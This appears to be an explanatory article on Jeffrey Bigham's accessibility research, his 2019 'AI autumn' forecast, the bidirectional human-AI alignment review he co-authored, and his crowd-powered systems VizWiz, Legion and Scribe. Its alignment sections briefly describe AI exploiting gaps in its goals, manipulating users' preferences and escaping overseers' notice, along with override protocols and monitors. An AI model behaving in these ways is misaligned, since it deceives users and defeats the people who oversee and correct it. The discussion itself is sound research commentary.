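# Jeffrey Bigham on human-AI alignment, accessibility and human-centered AI

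## Who is Jeffrey Bigham, and what does he mean by human-centered AI?

Jeffrey P. Bigham is a computer scientist who works on accessibility, crowdsourcing and the design of AI systems. Virginia Tech's *Spring 2026 CHCI@VT Distinguished Speaker* (2026) lists him as an associate professor in the Human-Computer Interaction and Language Technologies Institutes at Carnegie Mellon University and Director of Human-Centered Machine Learning at Apple. Much of his software is for people with disabilities, especially blind people. Some of it uses machine learning, some relies on human workers who answer over the internet while the user waits, and some uses both.

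Bigham's field, human-computer interaction (HCI), is the study and design of how people use computers. HCI researchers typically build something, watch people use it and look for where it fails them. Accessibility is the design of technology so that people with disabilities can use it. A blind person usually operates a computer through a screen reader, software that speaks the content of the screen or sends it to a braille display. Screen readers rely on labels and descriptions that other people have to provide. The user may hear only the word "button" when a developer has left a button unlabelled, and nothing useful about a photograph that has no written description. Bigham has spent much of his career supplying that missing information.

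The term "alignment" comes from a different community, AI researchers, who use it for making AI systems act in accordance with people's goals and values. Jessica Hullman (2024), in *Who understands alignment anyway*, writes that the risks they want to avoid range from the mundane to the catastrophic. Critics, including some HCI researchers, complain that the term is nebulous. Hullman points out that these researchers' disagreements with machine learning predate the term. Gilbert (2024), in *HCC Is All You Need*, went further and argued that alignment is "just a type of Human-Centered Computing", an existing academic field that includes HCI.

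If Gilbert is right, people like Bigham were doing alignment for years before anyone called it that. The claim fits plain HCI questions, such as whether an image description serves a blind reader, better than it fits the question of whether a model is deceiving the people who oversee it, which watching users may not answer. Bigham co-authored a paper in this discussion, *Position: Towards Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (Shen, Knearem and colleagues, 2025), but he came to the subject through accessibility.

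### From web access to Apple

Bigham earned a bachelor's degree in computer science at Princeton in 2003 and a doctorate at the University of Washington in 2009. His doctoral work on web access for blind people included WebInSight, which added descriptions to web images that lacked them, and WebAnywhere, a screen reader that ran from a web page. WebAnywhere let a blind person use a computer in a library or an airport without installing anything. Speech software and web browsers already existed, but blind users had no way to combine them on someone else's computer. Noticing that problem required some knowledge of blind people's daily lives.

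*MIT Technology Review* put him on its list of 35 innovators under 35 in the year he finished. He became an assistant professor at the University of Rochester, then moved to Carnegie Mellon in 2013, according to *Jeffrey P. Bigham*, a profile in The Org's business directory. During this period he built crowd-powered systems, which recruit people online to do part of the work while the user waits. One example is VizWiz, which let a blind person photograph something and ask a question about it. According to an older research summary, Make4all's *Jeff Bigham*, he was already trying to automate the workers' tasks by adding computer vision to VizWiz and speech recognition to a system called Scribe. The summary also lists work on dyslexia, including tools to help people read and write and, eventually, to diagnose the condition earlier.

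By May 2019 he was spending time at Apple, starting a research group on machine learning and accessibility. He summarized his outlook in the abstract of a talk he gave that month at the University of Washington. He wrote that one goal of AI is to create machines that perceive, reason and understand as humans do, which is "hard and many years off". But he added that it was becoming possible to imagine AI that makes the world accessible "regardless of how one perceives, reasons, or understands".

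The first half of that statement measures AI by how closely a machine resembles a person, and the second by what a person can do with the machine. By the second measure, a captioning program succeeds if a deaf student can follow the lecture, regardless of how much the program understands. AI can improve by this measure without becoming more like a person. This is the core of what Bigham means by human-centered AI: work that starts from a human need and is judged by how well it serves the people who use it.

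### The "AI autumn" argument

A month before that talk, Bigham made a broader version of the case in a blog post, "The Coming AI Autumn". The title plays on "AI winter", the term for a period when inflated expectations collapse and research funding disappears. Bigham expected a harvest instead, though many people in 2019 expected another winter.

Bigham began by arguing that the hype was already deflating. "Hype deflates when humans are considered," he wrote, in a passage that Clark (2019) reproduced in issue 142 of the AI research newsletter *Import AI*. His example was the self-driving car. Driving along familiar roads in good light is only part of what a human driver does. Drivers also find their passengers, buy petrol, sometimes fix the car, keep drunk passengers out of danger and walk elderly ones into the hospital. An engineer who automates the steering has automated only one of these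 tasks, and people who see the others lower their expectations.

Machine learning once required specialists to build each system more or less by hand. In a passage that appears in The Next Web's *Autumn is coming* (2019), Bigham wrote, "Powerful ML is increasingly captured in easy-to-use libraries", meaning packages of ready-made code that an ordinary programmer can use. Once a technique is easy to use, knowing it is no longer much of an advantage.

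Bigham argued that the ability to choose the right problem remains scarce. He wanted problems "both important enough to matter" and "narrow enough" for particular machine learning methods to work on them. Important problems tend to be broad, and many narrow ones are trivial, so finding problems that meet both conditions takes close knowledge of what people are trying to do. He complained that developers often considered the human side of a machine learning system too late. He concluded that those who could apply the technology to real human problems would become "the most important tech people out there", and he advised anyone who wanted to share in the benefits to study HCI.

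Separately, Bigham advised people who wanted to build truly intelligent AI to escape what he called "the stranglehold of deep learning" and stop worrying about practical uses. Deep learning, the training of large layered neural networks, was behind nearly all the decade's successes. He assumed that it would yield useful tools but that general intelligence would need something else.

The post is partly a recruitment pitch. Bigham, then a PhD director at Carnegie Mellon, tells readers that the skills they need are the ones "we teach in our HCI curriculum". That doesn't make his argument wrong, but an HCI professor's forecast of a great future for HCI is worth checking against later events.

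### How the forecast held up

Bigham's claim about hype held up reasonably well for three and a half years and then failed. In September 2021, Vanian (2021), in *A.I. avoids a long, cold winter*, looked back on expectations from five years earlier that self-driving cars would shuttle people around cities and robots would cook and serve pizza. Those grand promises had faded, but no winter had followed. Thirteen months later, Fortune ran a gloomier headline about self-driving cars, the example Bigham had chosen: *A long cold winter is here for self driving cars* (2022). Both newsletters fit his prediction, though two are slim evidence of a public mood.

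OpenAI released ChatGPT six weeks after that second headline. The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* describes how a program that could write essays, poems and convincing peer reviews astonished both AI researchers and ordinary people. Google, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft followed with rivals, and excitement about AI grew instead of gradually cooling. Improved versions have appeared every few months since.

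Some of that excitement was also earned, which counts against the forecast more than a return of hype alone would. Bigham expected the gains to come from narrow problems, each matched to a suitable method. A chatbot is a single general system that people use for thousands of different tasks, most of which its makers didn't choose in advance. It is also a product of deep learning, on a far larger scale than anything in 2019. So the advice to leave deep learning behind in pursuit of general intelligence has aged worse than anything else in the post. In *AI alignment is a human problem*, Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute now describe systems that "can solve expert-level problems but exhibit unintuitive failure modes". Given those failures, people can still debate whether such systems understand as humans do, but it is very hard to argue that deep learning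 was a dead end.

Driverless cars have since made a comeback, and companies such as Waymo now run them as taxis in several American cities. Some of the jobs on Bigham's list still have to be done, because staff must charge and clean the cars and help when one gets stuck. But companies could give the jobs he named to other people or do without them, and those jobs did not stop the cars from arriving.

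His claim about the value of HCI skills should be judged separately, because it could be right even if the hype never deflated. His premise about ease of use came true more fully than he suggested, because a person can now use a powerful model by typing a sentence, without a software library or any programming. Easier building makes judgement about what to build more valuable, but there is also less need for a specialist if anyone can apply a model to their own problem.

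Since 2022, the engineers who trained the large models have had a much better claim to being "the most important tech people out there" than HCI graduates have. But a weaker version of Bigham's prediction looks sound, because questions that HCI researchers used to ask mostly among themselves have moved into the mainstream of AI. Apple convened a workshop on human-centered machine learning in 2024. An April 2026 meeting in Barcelona was devoted entirely to bidirectional human-AI alignment, and one paper there, *Building Intelligent User Interfaces for Human-AI Alignment* (2026), set out to advance alignment through interface design. This is evidence that researchers are interested, but a fair test of Bigham's prediction would need evidence about both who gets hired and who makes the decisions.

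### Human-centered AI after ChatGPT

In his workshop slides from about 2023, *How might HCI engage with easy access to unintuitive statistical likelihoods*, Bigham drops the search for narrow problems and takes general-purpose models as given. The title describes what a language model offers. Such a model learns from enormous amounts of text which words are likely to follow which, and produces likely continuations on request. People have had little practice judging what is likely in this sense, so the results often surprise them.

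The slides list four jobs for HCI. One is "hard design work" to make sure that everyone benefits, which means fitting features to what particular users need and can do. A capable model does not accomplish this on its own. The example is a help desk for local entrepreneurs, a project that Yasmine Kotturi led. Clients brought it the many uncommon computing problems that no standard product covers.

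A second job is to work out where a model's guesses belong in human activity. "Humans are not stochastic parrots", one of Bigham's slides reads, borrowing a critics' phrase for language models that string words together by probability, "but even as we are creative, we are probable". Much of what people write is predictable, so a machine could write it for them. The hope is that machines will do the tedious parts and leave people the rest. On the slide, Bigham asks which parts are tedious. He cites a study, with Stephanie Valencia as first author, of agency in conversations where one person speaks through a communication device. A program that finishes sentences would save that person real effort, but it might also say things they didn't mean, and only they can tell which has happened.

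The third job bears most directly on alignment. Bigham classes several standard techniques for controlling a model's behaviour as design. They include reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers; Constitutional AI, in which a model criticises and revises its own answers against a written set of principles; and red teaming, in which testers try to provoke bad behaviour. He observes that if developers could write down every rule for a model's behaviour, they would not need machine learning. They therefore have to shape the behaviour indirectly, through examples, ratings and tests, each of which involves a choice about what a good output is.

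Image descriptions show how quickly such choices become questions of value. The slides include the caption "Three people smiling on a track" and cite a study, with Cynthia Bennett as first author, of how descriptions should treat race, gender and disability. A caption like this can be accurate and still leave out something the people in the photograph would want a reader to know, or include something they would not. Greater accuracy doesn't settle what the caption should include, so somebody has to ask the people concerned.

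The last job is to invent new ways of using computers that build on the ones people already use. Bigham cites his work with Jason Wu on software that recognises the parts of an app's screen. He also predicts that by 2033 interaction will be both more and less familiar than we think, a prediction vague enough that it would be hard to prove wrong.

Apple's corporate definition overlaps with Bigham's but is not identical. Apple's *HCML workshop 2024* describes technology that prioritises the needs and values of the people using it, and that complements and enhances human capabilities "rather than replacing them". Bigham's work doesn't entirely fit that last phrase, because automating a crowd-powered system replaces the workers who used to answer. It counts as human-centered because the human at the centre is the user. In his biography for MIT CSAIL's *HCI Seminar*, he also focuses on users,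 saying he wants his systems to help people work with machine learning responsibly and do "interesting and useful things" with it.

### Tireless models and AI risk

In a short 2026 post about a report from OpenAI, Bigham returned to how strange these systems are. AI researchers use "jaggedness" to describe how a model can manage tasks that experts find hard and then fail at something a child could do. Bigham wrote that this unevenness becomes harder to grasp because models are tireless. He may mean that persistence hides the pattern. People judge a colleague's ability partly by how much effort a task takes, but a model can keep trying long after a person would have given up. An observer who sees only the eventual success learns little about what the model can do reliably.

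The post also mentions a paperclip factory. Paperclips have been a stock image of AI risk since the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagined a machine that makes them at the expense of everything else, including humanity. A tireless system with uneven judgement does call that machine to mind, but we can't infer from a passing remark how likely Bigham thinks such a disaster is.

Other first-hand statements from him on catastrophic risk, or on how governments should regulate AI, are hard to find. The Org lists his Apple title as Director of Human-Centered Machine Intelligence and Responsible AI, which suggests that his work involves some of these questions but doesn't show what he thinks about them. His silence doesn't reveal much either, because Apple is a guarded company. The public record is too thin to tell how worried he is about AI.

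## What does the bidirectional alignment review argue, and what was Bigham's part in it?

Bigham's main published connection to alignment is a long literature review and the shorter position paper that came out of it. In *Towards Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, Shen, Knearem and colleagues (2024) criticize AI researchers for usually treating alignment as static and one-way. On that view, people say what they want, developers build it into the system, and alignment is considered complete once the system's objectives match.

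The review argues that this misses both the many failures that appear only when people use a system and the ways that using AI changes people. Shen and a co-author had earlier found that explanations of AI decisions did not help people catch the AI's errors, though developers thought the explanations effective. The review also cites a study by Li and colleagues in which AI assistance changed how people saw their writing, how they went about it and how well they did it. A system that suits its users at release may no longer suit them once a year of use has changed them.

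The complaint is a little unfair to AI safety researchers, some of whom have worked for years on how people can supervise systems that are hard to check. The review lists this problem, "scalable oversight", among the field's known challenges. But these researchers have mostly studied how supervisors can correct AI systems, and much less often how using those systems changes the supervisors.

### Two directions and four questions

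The proposed framework, bidirectional human-AI alignment, has two halves. The familiar half is aligning AI to humans, in which developers train, steer and customise a system using what people specify. Aligning humans to AI means supporting people in "understanding, critiquing, collaborating with, and adapting to AI advancements". Because this definition includes criticism, it is not a call for obedience. "Humans" also includes people who never use AI but are affected by it.

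Shen and colleagues follow the philosopher Iason Gabriel in making human values the goal of alignment, rather than instructions or preferences. Instructions leave out things we care about. People can prefer things that harm them, and their preferences adapt to their circumstances. They sort 69 example values using a theory by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, and add a category for what people want from AI as a tool, such as usability. Because groups disagree about values, Shen and colleagues want AI to reflect those of many groups.

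Each half of the framework contains two research questions. Take a student who writes essays with an AI assistant:

- Which values do people specify, and how? The student wants accurate sentences that still sound like her. She can write that as an instruction or rate the suggestions, and the suggestions she deletes are evidence too.
- How do developers build those values in? They can train the model on many people's ratings before release, adapt it to one group's writing, or let the student steer it as she works. Then they have to test whether any of this succeeded.
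- How do people learn to perceive, explain and criticise AI? The student has to discover that a fluent paragraph can contain an invented reference, and work out when a suggestion deserves her trust.
- How do people and society change their behaviour? She may draft less and edit more. Her teacher may set different assignments, and her university may write rules about authorship.

A student who now mostly edits will want something different from the next version of the assistant, so she will specify different values for it. Later research supports this loop. *Data-Prompt Co-Evolution* (2025) links bidirectional alignment to "criteria drift", Shankar and colleagues' term for how people's standards change as they look at a model's outputs. If people form their standards partly by seeing outputs, developers cannot collect them all beforehand. I think this is the best argument for studying both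 directions together.

### How the authors chose their papers

The review followed PRISMA, a standard procedure for systematic reviews. The team gathered 34,213 records, nearly all from conferences in HCI, natural language processing and machine learning, and mostly published between January 2019 and January 2024. Keyword screening cut these to 2,136. The team then checked each paper against six research questions and a list of exclusions, and coded the 411 that remained. Shen annotated every paper after reading its abstract and introduction, and twelve colleagues each annotated a share.

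Once the framework was final, two authors independently coded each paper again to mark which parts of the framework it covered. Their raw agreement was 0.78, which somewhat overstates how reliable their coding was because it includes matches that would occur by chance.

The review's account of how papers were selected is partly inconsistent. The flow chart shows 1,734 exclusions from the 2,136 screened papers, which leaves 402, not 411. The authors also added papers from AI ethics conferences and related work, which may explain the other nine, but they don't make that connection. A paper supposedly needed only one listed keyword in its title or abstract, yet the list includes "model", which surely appears in far more than 6 per cent of machine learning abstracts, so the authors presumably required some combination. The framework doesn't depend on the exact count, but another team would struggle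 to rebuild the same collection.

The bidirectional alignment review oddly excludes Bigham's main subjects, which are interaction for accessibility, mobile interaction, and interaction through voice or speech. "Accessibility" still appears in its table of values, grouped with utility and convenience. The exclusions had a practical reason, since the review concentrates on language models that work with text. But they also leave out a field with long experience of people coping with technology that doesn't fit them.

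### Gaps and future challenges

The reviewed papers on aligning AI to humans relied heavily on explicit feedback such as ratings, and tested systems automatically much more often than with people. No paper examined certain values on the review's list, including loyalty and protection of the environment.

The other half had four main gaps. Researchers had done a lot to explain particular AI decisions but little to teach AI literacy, the general skills people need to understand, use and criticise AI. They had not fully explored how to audit AI for various ethical values. They usually treated AI as an assistant less capable than its user, so they had little to offer on AI that is equally or more capable. They had also paid too little attention to AI's effects on society.

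These gaps are in computing research and may not exist in other fields. Scholars of education, law and sociology publish on AI literacy and social effects in places the search didn't cover, and Shen and colleagues acknowledge that their sources and their team come mostly from computing. The search's limited coverage is less likely to explain the gap concerning capable AI, because one would expect that work to appear at computing conferences.

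The authors then set out three challenges, ordered from near-term to long-term, with work for both halves in each:

| Challenge | Aligning AI to humans | Aligning humans to AI |
|---|---|---|
| Specification game: AI exploits gaps in the goals people give it | Build fuller and more varied values into training | Design interfaces that draw out what people want in context |
| Dynamic co-evolution: people and AI keep changing each other | Keep updating AI as values and society change | Help people check AI's work, learn from it and use AI more capable than they are |
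| Safeguarding co-adaptation: more autonomous AI takes riskier steps towards its goals | Make those steps understandable and easy to stop | Train people to spot and interrupt dangerous behaviour |

### Bigham's credited contribution

The 2024 review has 24 authors. Hua Shen, then at the University of Michigan, started and led the project, coded all the papers and drafted the first version of the framework. Bigham was one of eight advisors, ranked below the three "project leading advisors", who worked on every section.

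An appendix listing each person's contributions credits Bigham with work on the part of the framework about aligning humans to AI, on the "vision on the status quo of alignment research", and on discussions of future work. He also helped revise and proofread the paper. He is the only one of the eight advisors credited specifically with work on aligning humans to AI, while three others are credited with work on aligning AI to humans.

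That fits his background, but the appendix doesn't identify any particular idea as his. We also can't infer his personal views from the text. For instance, the review lists existential risk among the challenges of alignment, with the distancing phrase "some AI researchers claim". That wording might reflect Bigham's opinion, a compromise among two dozen people, or one drafter's choice that nobody else questioned.

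### The 2025 paper and what followed

Bigham and twenty of his co-authors on the review also co-wrote the position paper at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. In it, Shen and colleagues turned the review into an appeal to researchers to "explicitly define and critically reflect on" alignment. The abstract emphasises somewhat different gaps: long-term interaction, the modelling of human values, and mutual understanding.

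The label also changed from "aligning humans to AI" to "aligning humans with AI", which no longer suggests that AI is the fixed standard people must meet. The framework itself changed less. Shen presented it in a tutorial at the same conference, and the slides in *Human-AI Alignment* by Shen, Gordon and colleagues (2025) still have four main questions, eleven sub-questions and the same three challenges.

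By then the idea had become a small research movement. In April 2025 Shen, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, ran a workshop on it at the machine learning conference ICLR, focusing on machine learning techniques. Shen, Knearem and colleagues (2025), in a proposal with the same title, planned a session that month at CHI, the main HCI conference. *Human-AI Interaction Alignment* (Shen, Knearem and colleagues, 2025), the plan for a 2026 workshop in Barcelona, reported that the ICLR workshop received more than 100 submissions and the CHI session filled its room. It gave more space to questions about people, such as how to preserve their agency and how to measure effects on trust and social well-being.

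Bigham is not listed among the fifteen organisers at ICLR or the CHI 2025 proposal's eleven authors. He was not a presenter or panellist at the tutorial, and he neither organised the 2026 workshop nor gave a keynote there. Two of his fellow advisors, Joyce Chai and Diyi Yang, did help organise the ICLR event. Bigham may have attended some of these meetings, but Shen and a changing group of colleagues carried the agenda forward.

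### Does the framework shift work onto users?

A duty for people to adapt gives developers an excuse not to fix their products. *OptAgent* (2026), a paper on AI agents that help run buildings, illustrates how this could happen even with good intentions. In its benchmark, an agent's reliability seemed to depend strongly on how users phrased their requests. A vague request can cause an early planning error that spreads through the later steps, and the problem is worse with small models on limited hardware. The paper recommends that users learn to state their goals and constraints clearly and that agents learn to ask for missing information. This is sensible, but people who can afford only a small model will have to learn the most.

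Oyemike, Akpan and Hervé-Berdys (2025), in *Alignment Debt*, measured this kind of burden. They surveyed 411 AI users in Kenya and Nigeria about the extra work people do when AI doesn't fit their circumstances. Among the 385 whose answers they could classify, 51.9 per cent reported cultural or linguistic problems, such as an assistant that mishandled their dialect. Another 43.1 per cent had trouble with infrastructure, including slow connections and expensive data, and 33.8 per cent with unreliable or locally irrelevant information. (People could report more than one problem.)

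Among people who had encountered unreliable information, 91.5 per cent said they checked the AI's answers, compared with 80.8 per cent of the others. The gap is modest and most people were checking anyway, so AI's poor fit with African conditions explains only some of the checking, which also doesn't help with a slow connection. The survey can't establish which came first, because people who check more will find more errors.

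Oyemike and colleagues criticise AI products, not the bidirectional framework, but their survey exposes a problem for it. The framework encourages users to check an AI's answers critically, while *Alignment Debt* counts that checking as unpaid labour. It can be both. A user in Nairobi who catches a false statement about Kenyan law has adapted well, but a better model would have spared her the work. The reviewers were also likely to overlook users like her because their selection criteria favoured research on English.

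Shen and colleagues ask for "equal emphasis" on both directions and never excuse developers from aligning AI with people, which answers the charge that they want people to submit to AI. But equal emphasis doesn't settle who should act when a person and a system don't fit, and without a rule for that, the work will tend to fall on whoever has the least power to refuse it. A reasonable rule would be that developers fix what they can and users adapt to what remains. Bigham's own accessibility work mostly follows this rule, by repairing software instead of training blind people to put up with its faults.

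### Can it tell good adaptation from bad?

The review's phrase "adapting to AI advancements" describes both a student who learns to catch her AI assistant's mistakes and one who stops reading what it writes. The framework includes research on trust and reliance, and the authors clearly prefer the first student, but the definition needs a further test to tell them apart.

*SPEAR* (2026), a set of five principles for aligning people and AI agents, supplies one. Under these principles, human adaptation may or may not improve alignment, depending on whether people's expectations and reliance become "calibrated to the system's actual capabilities, behavior, and limitations". In one example, a travel agent program tells a user that her airport preference applies only to the current booking, so she knows not to count on it next time. By this test, the student who stopped reading has adapted badly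 unless her assistant is reliable enough to justify it.

Calibration addresses over-reliance but not manipulation, since a person can know exactly how accurate an assistant is and still absorb its political opinions. The 2025 tutorial by Shen and colleagues addresses manipulation more directly than the 2024 definition did. It lists "subjects", people vulnerable to persuasion and manipulation, among the roles humans play in alignment. It also presents work by Micah Carroll and colleagues, who model a person's preferences as something an AI's actions can change. This raises the question of whether a system should serve the user's earlier preferences or her later ones. A system that aims for her eventual approval has an incentive to change her preferences to ones that are easier to satisfy.

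*Co-Alignment* (2025) tested a numerical limit on mutual influence. AI agents and simulated humans adapted to each other under a cap on how far behaviour could shift, measured by the statistical difference between two probability distributions. The paper reports a 23 per cent gain in robustness under unfamiliar conditions. However, the simulated humans had no political opinions that could be changed. The cap also limits the amount of change regardless of direction, so a small push towards a false belief could stay within it while a large improvement in someone's understanding exceeded it. The paper leaves open how much influence on human thinking is appropriate.

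The 2024 review addresses this problem in its third challenge, safeguarding co-adaptation. It proposes "robust override protocols" that let people halt or redirect an AI, and methods for checking the AI's honesty against its internal activity, rather like a polygraph. On the human side, it proposes practice in simulated emergencies, dashboards that raise alerts, and automated monitors that flag unusual behaviour. These are good protections against an AI that does something its overseer would object to. They help much less if months of working with the AI have changed what the overseer objects to, because the overseer may no longer want to intervene.

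Manipulation would also damage the first half of the framework, because developers learn what people want partly by watching them. *A Statistical Case Against Empirical Human–AI Alignment* (2025) warns that aligning AI to observed preferences can build in biases and limitations, and recommends prescriptive alignment as one alternative. Shen and colleagues partly avoid this criticism by aligning AI to values rather than preferences. But they also want systems to infer values from people's behaviour, and if earlier models have already shaped that behaviour, later models will learn from the result.

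### Which assumptions has stronger AI overtaken?

The review covers research up to January 2024, and parts of it are dated. Shen and colleagues wrote that current AI systems "lag behind humans in many tasks", so they gave people the job of identifying and handling AI's mistakes. The advice to check AI's work still holds, but fewer people can follow it now that AI beats experts at many tasks, however unevenly. One of the proposed tools, an interface where users ask an AI to justify its answer step by step, works best when the user can judge each step herself.

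The review anticipated this. It criticised the literature for assuming a weaker assistant, and called for research on how people could validate work "beyond their abilities". Its list of problems has held up better than its timetable, which put safeguards against autonomous AI at the long-term end, after better ways to specify values and keep up with social change. Developers have since released agents that carry out long tasks with little supervision, so people need those safeguards now, before the earlier work is finished.

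## How did his systems combine human workers with machines?

Bigham built his crowd-powered systems mostly in the 2010s, for work that AI could not yet do. In 2010, for example, no program could answer an arbitrary question about a photograph. AI can now do nearly all of that work. The workers came mainly from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace where people do small jobs for small payments. Bigham had many collaborators, including two of his doctoral students. Walter Lasecki, at Rochester, was first author of the papers on Legion, Scribe and Chorus, and Ting-Hao Huang, at Carnegie Mellon, led the work on Evorus.

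### VizWiz: questions about photographs

A blid person who wanted to know which of two cans held the corn usually had to ask someone sighted. Software that read printed text aloud from a phone's camera cost about $1,000 and often failed on product labels and handwritten menus. *VizWiz* (Bigham, Jayant and colleagues, 2010) let the user take a photograph with an iPhone, speak a question and hear answers from several human workers. The workers could also answer the user's specific question, such as the price of the cheapest salad, when a text reader would recite the whole menu.

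The main difficulty was the wait for workers to find a job. To shorten it, the team's software, quikTurkit, began recruiting when the phone signaled that the user had started taking a picture, on average 78 seconds before the question was ready. quikTurkit posted up to 64 times as many jobs as it needed, under different titles and prices, to keep them near the top of the listings. Each job contained three questions. Workers who arrived early answered old questions, and a new question went to the next worker to finish an answer.

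Eleven blind iPhone users tried VizWiz for a week and asked 82 questions. The first answer took 133 seconds on average, and each question received an average of 3.3 answers, at a total cost of about seven cents. The team counted an accurate explanation of why a photograph was unusable as a correct answer. By that measure, the first answer was correct 87 per cent of the time, and every question had a correct answer by the third. Only 55 of the questions could be answered from the photograph. Seventeen photographs were too blurry and nine were too dark. Speech recognition transcribed only 13 questions correctly, so workers had to listen to the recordings.

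A second version warned users about dark or blurry pictures, and the team kept a pool of about eight workers busy all day. Three of the original participants asked 15 questions and waited 27 seconds on average. The trial was tiny and changed two things at once, but most of the improvement probably came from having workers already available.

The team also split one task between a worker and the phone. With an extension called LocateIt, a remote worker outlined an object in a photograph, then the phone used its sensors and computer vision to guide the user towards it with sounds. Seven blind and low-vision people used it to find particular cereal boxes on shelves of 15. They took about as long as with a talking barcode scanner (92 seconds compared with 86), but chose the right box first time in only 12 of 21 attempts, whereas they always found it with the scanner. Researchers stood in for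 the remote workers, so the test showed little about how the whole system would perform.

Bigham and colleagues wanted to start from "what blind people want and then try to automate" it, rather than from what computer vision could already do. In 2018 Danna Gurari, Bigham and other researchers published a dataset of more than 31,000 questions from VizWiz users, each with ten crowdsourced answers, for training and testing computer vision. Many of the photographs were blurred or badly framed, so a model also had to detect when it couldn't answer.

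### What the workers earned

VizWiz was cheap because it paid workers very little. Half the jobs paid one cent, and the rest paid two or three. Workers averaged 36 seconds per question, so a job of three questions took 108 seconds. They therefore earned between 33 cents and a dollar an hour, when the US federal minimum wage was $7.25.

Bigham later helped to measure how common such pay was. Hara, Adams and colleagues (2017), in *A Data-Driven Analysis of Workers' Earnings on Amazon Mechanical Turk*, recorded 2,676 workers doing 3.8 million tasks. The median worker earned about $2 an hour, and only 4 per cent earned more than $7.25. These figures depend on how one counts unpaid time, such as looking for tasks or doing work that requesters reject. The average requester paid more than $11 an hour, but lower-paying requesters posted much more work.

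VizWiz thus paid poorly even by Mechanical Turk's standards, and counting the time workers spent finding the job would lower their hourly pay further. The low price helped blind users, who said they would pay about $5 a month on average for the service. A fair wage would have required a subsidy, a higher price or fewer answers to each question.

Users also gave up some privacy. A blind person can't check what else is in a picture, so a photo of a medicine bottle might show a stranger the patient's name. Bigham and colleagues noted that some people might still prefer an anonymous worker to a friend for a sensitive question.

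### Legion: several people at one set of controls

VizWiz workers each gave a separate answer, which doesn't work for a task that needs continuous control, such as steering a robot. A single remote worker might leave halfway through or do the task badly. *Real-time Crowd Control of Existing Interfaces* (Lasecki, Murray and colleagues, 2011) introduced Legion, which let several workers operate the same program together. The user drew a box around part of the screen, described the task and listed the permitted keys. Workers watched live video of that area, and Legion combined their key presses and clicks into one stream of commands. The box and the list of keys also limited what strangers could see and do, though the team acknowledged that this did not make the system fully secure.

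Lasecki and colleagues compared five rules for combining the inputs. They tested each rule ten times, with a ten-minute limit, on driving a small robot around obstacles and into a tea kettle a few feet away.

| Rule | Whose commands reach the robot | Successful attempts | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solo | One worker's | 4 of 10 | 56 seconds |
| Mob | Everyone's, in order of arrival | 8 of 10 | 206 seconds |
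| Vote | The most popular command in each second | 8 of 10 | 232 seconds |
| Active | A random worker's, until that worker goes quiet | 10 of 10 | 166 seconds |
| Leader | Those of the worker who has agreed most with the others | 10 of 10 | 102 seconds |

Voting did badly because the majority's choices from moment to moment may not form a consistent plan. If half the workers want to pass an obstacle on the left and half on the right, small shifts in the vote can steer the robot straight into it. A leader can carry out one plan from start to finish.

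Legion chose the leader by giving each worker a weight and updating it at regular intervals:

new weight = α × old weight + (1 − α) × agreement

Agreement measures how closely the worker's mix of commands matches the whole crowd's, from close to 0 when they have almost nothing in common to 1 when the proportions match. The constant α, which is below 1, sets how much the worker's previous weight counts. If α were 0.5 and a worker with a weight of 0.8 began pressing keys that nobody else pressed, that weight would fall to just over 0.4, and the worker would probably lose control.

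The paper reports that the leader rule was significantly faster than picking a worker at random. But times varied enormously, and ten attempts with each method is weak evidence for ranking them. On a second task, copying a table from a whiteboard into a spreadsheet, each method succeeded nine times out of ten, while voting never did. A spreadsheet offers so many possible keys and clicks that workers rarely chose the same one at the same moment.

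Agreement is also only a stand-in for doing the job well. Workers earned a bonus for agreeing with the crowd, and when an early version showed them the crowd's choices, they copied those. After the team hid the choices, several workers emailed to complain that the program wasn't following their instructions.

Lasecki and colleagues also tried letting the crowd pick word suggestions for someone typing on an on-screen keyboard, which many people with motor impairments use. Workers often interrupted the typist by choosing a word too early. Bigham later worried about the same problem in sentence-completion software.

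### Scribe: captions from fragments

A deaf student who wanted live captions in 2012 could hire a professional for $120 to $200 an hour, booked in advance, or use speech recognition that often produced nonsense. Ordinary typists were cheaper but too slow, since people speak at about 141 words a minute and participants in the Scribe study typed at 77. Scribe, described in *Real-Time Captioning by Groups of Non-Experts* (Lasecki, Miller and colleagues, 2012), had each person type only part of the speech and used software to join the parts.

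To keep workers from all typing the same words, Scribe raised the volume for four seconds and lowered it for six, at different times for different workers. In the electrical engineering recordings, workers typed 55 per cent of the words spoken during their loud periods and 23 per cent of those spoken during their quiet periods.

Suppose a lecturer says "we have a crystal that has a two-fold axis", and three workers type:

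- we have a crystal
- have a crystal that has
- has a two-fold axis

The top two fragments share "have a crystal", so the software lines them up there. The last one begins with "has", where the middle one stops. Joining them gives the full sentence, although nobody typed more than five of its nine words.

Real fragments contain typing errors and repeated words, so overlap alone is not enough. Scribe built a network that linked each word to the words that might follow it. It weighted the links using what the workers had typed and statistics on common English phrases, then followed the strongest path. If one worker typed "fiel" and two typed "file", Scribe chose "file". Readers could require more agreement between workers, which removed errors but also left out more words.

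The team tested Scribe on four five-minute clips from MIT lectures. The merged captions, which a deaf student would read, covered 74 per cent of the words. A professional covered 88.5 per cent, speech recognition 32 per cent and a typical worker 29 per cent. The 93.2 per cent coverage reported in the paper's abstract is the share of words that at least one of ten workers typed. Scribe's words appeared after 2.9 seconds on average, faster than the professional's 4.4.

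Accuracy was a bigger weakness. Word error rate is the number of wrong, missing and extra words divided by the number of words spoken. With settings that balanced completeness against precision, Scribe's rate was 45 per cent, compared with 11 per cent for the professional and 63 per cent for speech recognition. Some errors are less harmful than others, and the people made more sensible ones than speech recognition, which turned "two-fold axis" into "twenty four lexus". Still, a chemistry student would struggle with so many errors in the captions, and Lasecki and colleagues left tests with deaf students in real settings for later.

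The savings were also smaller than they looked. The team expected to pay students $8 to $12 an hour, so the ten typists behind the best results would have cost $80 to $120 an hour, close to the price of a cheap professional. Students' stronger advantage was that they might be available at short notice.

Lasecki and colleagues expected speech recognition to contribute to Scribe and perhaps eventually replace its workers. Adding its output to one worker's typing raised the share of words captured from 28.5 to 55.3 per cent. With ten workers, the share rose only from 93.2 to 95.1 per cent. People and software made different mistakes, so the software helped most when there were few workers.

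### Chorus: a crowd that talks as one assistant

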